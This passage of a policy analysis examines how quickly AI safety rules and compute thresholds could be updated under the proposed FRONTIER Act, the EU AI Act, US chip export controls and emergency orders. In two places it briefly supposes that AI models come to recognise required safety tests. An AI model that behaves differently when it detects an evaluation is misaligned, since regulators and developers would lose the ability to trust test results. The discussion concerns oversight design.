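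According to Mark and Scher's figures, the formal steps of an American rulemaking can take eight months, not counting drafting. A new office would therefore probably miss the deadline unless the White House sped up its reviews.

A late framework rule would do limited damage, because large developers would have to publish a framework one year after enactment even if the rule wasn't ready, and the statute lists what the framework must contain. A late licensing rule would be more serious, because nobody has to hire a verifier until after the government has licensed one. An administration that disliked outside verification could prevent it by never finishing the licensing rule.

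Under the bill, a developer could also argue that it owes no fine for ignoring an updated requirement. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July text, a framework must conform to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. But the section that requires a framework lists what it must contain without mentioning those requirements, and the fines are for violating that section. Congress could fix this by adding a few words to the section.

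The Under Secretary would have to review the framework requirements at least once a year and update them as "necessary or appropriate". The bill sets no special waiting period for these updates, so a new requirement could normally take effect 30 days after publication, while changes to coverage would take far longer.

#### The longest delay for a threshold

The Under Secretary would review the coverage thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether to increase them. The bill sets no deadline for issuing a rule after that decision. A new threshold could not take effect until at least 180 days after it was published.

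Suppose the 10^26 threshold becomes too low just after a review, and the Under Secretary waits for the next one:

| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next review | 24 months |
| White House review of the proposed rule | 3 months |
| Public comment | 2 months |
| White House review of the final rule | 3 months |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 6 months |
| Total | 38 months |

Drafting the rule and answering comments would take additional time. Even without that time, frontier training computation would grow about 160-fold in 38 months if it kept growing fivefold a year. California's legislators could make the same change in two years, without any agency power, by acting promptly on each recommendation.

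The Under Secretary would not have to wait for a review before starting a rulemaking. An official who noticed the problem at once and started that day could finish in 14 months plus drafting time. Computation would grow about six and a half times in those 14 months, nearly half of which would be the compulsory wait at the end.

That wait makes little sense when the threshold is being raised. A long notice period protects companies that are about to take on new duties, but raising the threshold releases companies from duties they already have. Companies that an outdated threshold covers by mistake would have to comply for another six months.

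A 1997 US defence law let the president update a computing threshold. Companies had to notify the government before exporting computers above a set speed to about 50 countries, including China and Russia. The president could raise that speed, but the change could not take effect until 180 days after a report to Congress. President Clinton announced an increase in July 1999, and it took effect in January 2000. In the meantime, Apple began selling a desktop computer fast enough to exceed the old threshold. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days in 2000.

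#### A threshold that can only rise

The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. This conflicts with its own criteria, which require the Under Secretary to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to take account of better algorithms. If a developer used such algorithms to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the criteria would justify a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary could not set one. Only Congress could lower the threshold, so the 38-month calculation does not apply to that change.

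An increase might also be hard to undo. Suppose the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations then helped someone carry out a serious cyberattack. An agency that can issue a rule can usually repeal it, which would restore the original 10^26. But a developer could argue that Congress allowed only increases and that repealing one amounts to a decrease. The bill should settle this, because an official who cannot reverse an increase has good reason not to make one.

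The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small companies, as California's legislators probably did with SB 1047, but the revenue and spending thresholds already exempt them from the heaviest duties. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold while keeping the financial thresholds unchanged. Small developers would then have only the reporting duties.

The bill would also bar states from adopting or enforcing new obligations for AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed this text and the Under Secretary then did nothing, New York's office could not write a stricter reporting rule.

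### Rules that bind before anyone comments

American export controls on AI chips show how much time an agency can save by taking comments after a rule takes effect. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department released an interim rule restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and the limits on chips took effect two weeks later. Congress had made this possible in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export controls from notice and comment and from the usual court review.

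The 2022 rule required a licence for a chip that was both very fast and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. By early November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second. The department closed this gap with another interim rule, which dropped the data-exchange test and took effect in November 2023. The department could change its rules within weeks, but it took a year to correct this one because it had to decide what to do, which also caused the delay with the tick-size formula in finance.

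Asking for comments in advance might have exposed the weakness in the test, since chip designers would have seen it quickly. But it would also have given Chinese buyers months to stockpile chips, which is a good reason to skip that step. Advance comment is less of a problem for a rule that requires a new alignment test. A developer might rush a release to beat the deadline, but the agency could prevent most of that by applying the rule to models already on the market.

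The Biden administration used the same procedure for a much larger rule in its last full week. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 divided the world into three groups of countries, capped chip exports to most of them, and would have required licences to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had 120 days in which to both comment on the rule and prepare for it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

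Under the ordinary procedure, the outgoing administration could not have finished such a rule so quickly, and the next administration would have found the rule harder to drop. Courts can normally make an agency justify a repeal, as in the airbag case, but the exemption for export controls removes most of that protection. An AI safety law that copied the exemption would let each new president replace the previous one's requirements within weeks.

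The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could skip advance comment only for "good cause", which usually means an emergency or a trivial change. Courts do accept emergency claims, and in 2022 the Supreme Court upheld an interim rule requiring vaccination of health workers, although officials had spent about two months preparing it. An AI agency could make a similar case if developers found that their models were recognising a required test, but an emergency would be much harder to justify for a threshold that had been drifting for three years.

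Agencies also have less reason to take comments seriously once a rule is in force. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35 per cent of major rules without first publishing a proposal, and often did not respond to the comments they invited afterwards. Congress could address this by making an interim AI rule expire after, say, nine months unless the agency had answered the comments and issued a final version.

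### Decisions about one company or one model

The Commerce Department can move faster still by writing to a single company. In August 2022, six weeks before its general rule, it sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence, effective immediately, to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Another letter in April 2025 covered the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. By July, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences to sell the H20.

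*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the department also used this kind of letter in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Officials can issue these letters quickly because they do not have to write a standard that applies to everyone. Without such a standard, however, other companies cannot learn from a letter what they should do, and the recipient cannot easily show that it has been treated unfairly.

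The AI Act's power to designate a single model below the compute threshold is more orderly. The Commission must apply published criteria, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and how widely people use it. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months and can challenge the designation in court.

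Designation can be quick when the criteria are clear. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, companies had to publish their user numbers by 17 February 2023. The Commission designated the first 19 very large services on 25 April, less than ten weeks later. Zalando and Amazon sued over their designations and lost in 2025. But to make these designations, officials mainly had to compare user numbers with a fixed threshold of 45 million a month. They would need much more evidence to decide that an AI model was as dangerous as the largest models.

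Designation would let the Commission cover one efficiently trained model without extending the duties to every harmless model of the same size. But the Commission has to know about the model first, and the developer learns of its duties only after training. Designating models individually would also take a lot of work if dozens of small models reached dangerous capabilities in the same year. The FRONTIER Act has no designation power, and adding one would be useful even if Congress refused to let the Under Secretary lower the general threshold.

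### Guidance

The Commission can also set numerical thresholds through guidance. Its July 2025 guidelines suggest that a company modifying someone else's model takes on a provider's duties when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If fine-tuning became much more powerful, the Commission could change that fraction without asking the Parliament or the Council.

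The drawback is that a company can argue that its modification changed nothing important even though it used half the original computation, and a court may agree. In the United States, courts can also strike down guidance that an agency enforces as though it were a binding rule.

Legislators can give guidance more force by giving a legal benefit to developers who follow it. A statute could require developers to test for biological weapons risks by reliable methods, and presume that a developer complies if it uses the tests on the agency's current list. The agency could then replace a test within weeks of learning that models recognised it. Developers could still use their own tests if they showed that these were as good. Harmonised standards carry a similar presumption, but take years of committee work. The list would also give the agency considerable power over small developers, who may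 be unable to afford to prove that a different test works.

### Formulas that update themselves

An index changes a number by formula, so nobody has to decide on each update. For example, American law requires companies to notify the government of mergers above a certain size, and since 2005 officials have adjusted that threshold every year for growth in the national economy. By 2025, the threshold had risen from $50 million to $126.4 million without new legislation.

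An index for a compute threshold could take the form

threshold after *t* years = *T* × *g*^*t*

where *T* is the starting threshold and *g* is the yearly change. If legislators want to cover only the developers with the largest training runs, *g* should be about 5, the recent growth in frontier computation. If they want to cover models of constant capability, the threshold should fall as methods improve, so *g* should be 1 divided by the yearly gain in efficiency. Starting from 10^26, the threshold after two years would be 2.5 × 10^27 under the first choice. Under the second, it would be 2.8 × 10^25 if efficiency improved 1.9-fold a year and 1.1 × 10^25 if it improved threefold.

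Legislators would make the political choice once, when they chose what the formula should track. This answers much of the objection that officials should not decide how much risk the public bears. Developers would also know the threshold years in advance, which no other fast method allows. If the threshold in force on the day training started applied to the whole run, developers would not face a rule change partway through.

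A formula with the wrong growth rate becomes less accurate each year. If legislators assumed a 1.9-fold annual gain and the true figure was 3, the threshold would be about 2.5 times too high after two years and six times too high after four. The Commerce Department could recalculate the rate every year from data that developers had to report, much as ESMA recalculates trading activity.

An index can instead follow an event. The diffusion rule exempted the weights of models less powerful than the best model whose weights anyone could download, so the exemption would have grown automatically whenever a company released a stronger open model. This made sense for export controls, since there is no point in stopping a foreign buyer from getting a model worse than one they can download for free. It would be a poor basis for safety duties, because an open model that could help someone make a biological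 weapon would be no reason to stop testing closed models for the same ability. Such an index would also let a company weaken the rules for itself or its competitors by publishing a model.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be the fastest tool in the bill. If the Secretary of Commerce judged that a frontier model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could issue an order suspending or restricting its development, release or internal use. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and each violation could cost up to $10 million a day.

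An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue it, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
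4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but needs new findings based on the current facts.

The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. A developer could not escape the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. This part of the bill should stay current longer than the threshold, because it extends from a dangerous model to the models derived from it.

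This faster process weakens court review. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one. A developer could therefore lose the use of its main product for six weeks before a judge considered whether the evidence was adequate. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a court might never review it. The bill does bar the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts, so the Secretary could not keep renewing the order indefinitely.

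The Secretary would have to apply any testing methods the department had already published, but the bill does not require the department to publish any. Requiring publication would give developers fairer warning and give courts a standard to check the order against.

The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model mainly because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision is partly a response to the export controls on Fable and Mythos. However, a future administration could cite another national security reason, and a court would then have to decide what its real reason was.

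An emergency order can give an agency time to correct the rule that failed to prevent the danger. One provisional order and one final order together last 135 days, or about four and a half months. Two full renewals extend that to about ten months, which is long enough for the eight months of formal steps in an ordinary rulemaking if the agency drafts quickly. A statute could require the Secretary to start that rulemaking whenever a final order is renewed. Otherwise, officials might keep renewing orders instead of writing a rule that applies to everyone.

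### Writing a power that officials will use

A shorter procedure helps only if officials start it. The FRONTIER Act's two-year deadline for a published decision would be easier for a court to enforce than the AI Act's "when necessary" wording. The requirement would be better still if the decision had to cover whether the threshold was too high as well as too low, and if the deadline applied to issuing any new rule as well as to the review.

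Congress has sometimes gone further and specified what happens if an agency does nothing. In 1984 it banned the land disposal of untreated hazardous waste in stages. Each ban would start automatically unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards for that waste. The deadlines ran from 1986 to 1990, and the agency largely met them. Companies that would normally have welcomed a delay wanted the standards finished, because a complete ban would have been worse for them.

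An AI statute could use the same method. For example, if the Under Secretary had not published a decision on the compute threshold by 1 March, the threshold could fall by half on 1 September. Developers would have a reason to press for a decision and to supply the evidence for it. An overstretched office might publish a hasty decision to meet the date, so the statute would also need to let courts reject a decision that lacks proper reasons. The automatic change must also be tolerable, since it will sometimes take effect.

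The timetable could be shortened without removing public comment. Suppose the Under Secretary had to decide every six months, took comments for 30 days, answered them within another 30 and gave companies 60 days' notice, with no White House review. The longest delay would be ten months instead of 38, and frontier computation would grow about fourfold during that delay instead of 160-fold. Officials could update one number with settled criteria on this timetable, but they could not rewrite the whole set of framework requirements that quickly.

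Finally, Congress could set different conditions for raising and lowering a threshold. Before raising it, the Under Secretary could be required to identify the models that would no longer be covered and explain why none of them presents a catastrophic risk. Before lowering it, the Under Secretary could be required to exempt training runs already under way, using designation or an emergency order for any that looked dangerous. Congress could also limit each change to a factor of ten. Developers would then know roughly how far the threshold could move before their next training run, and a careless or hostile official could not exempt the whole industry with one rule.
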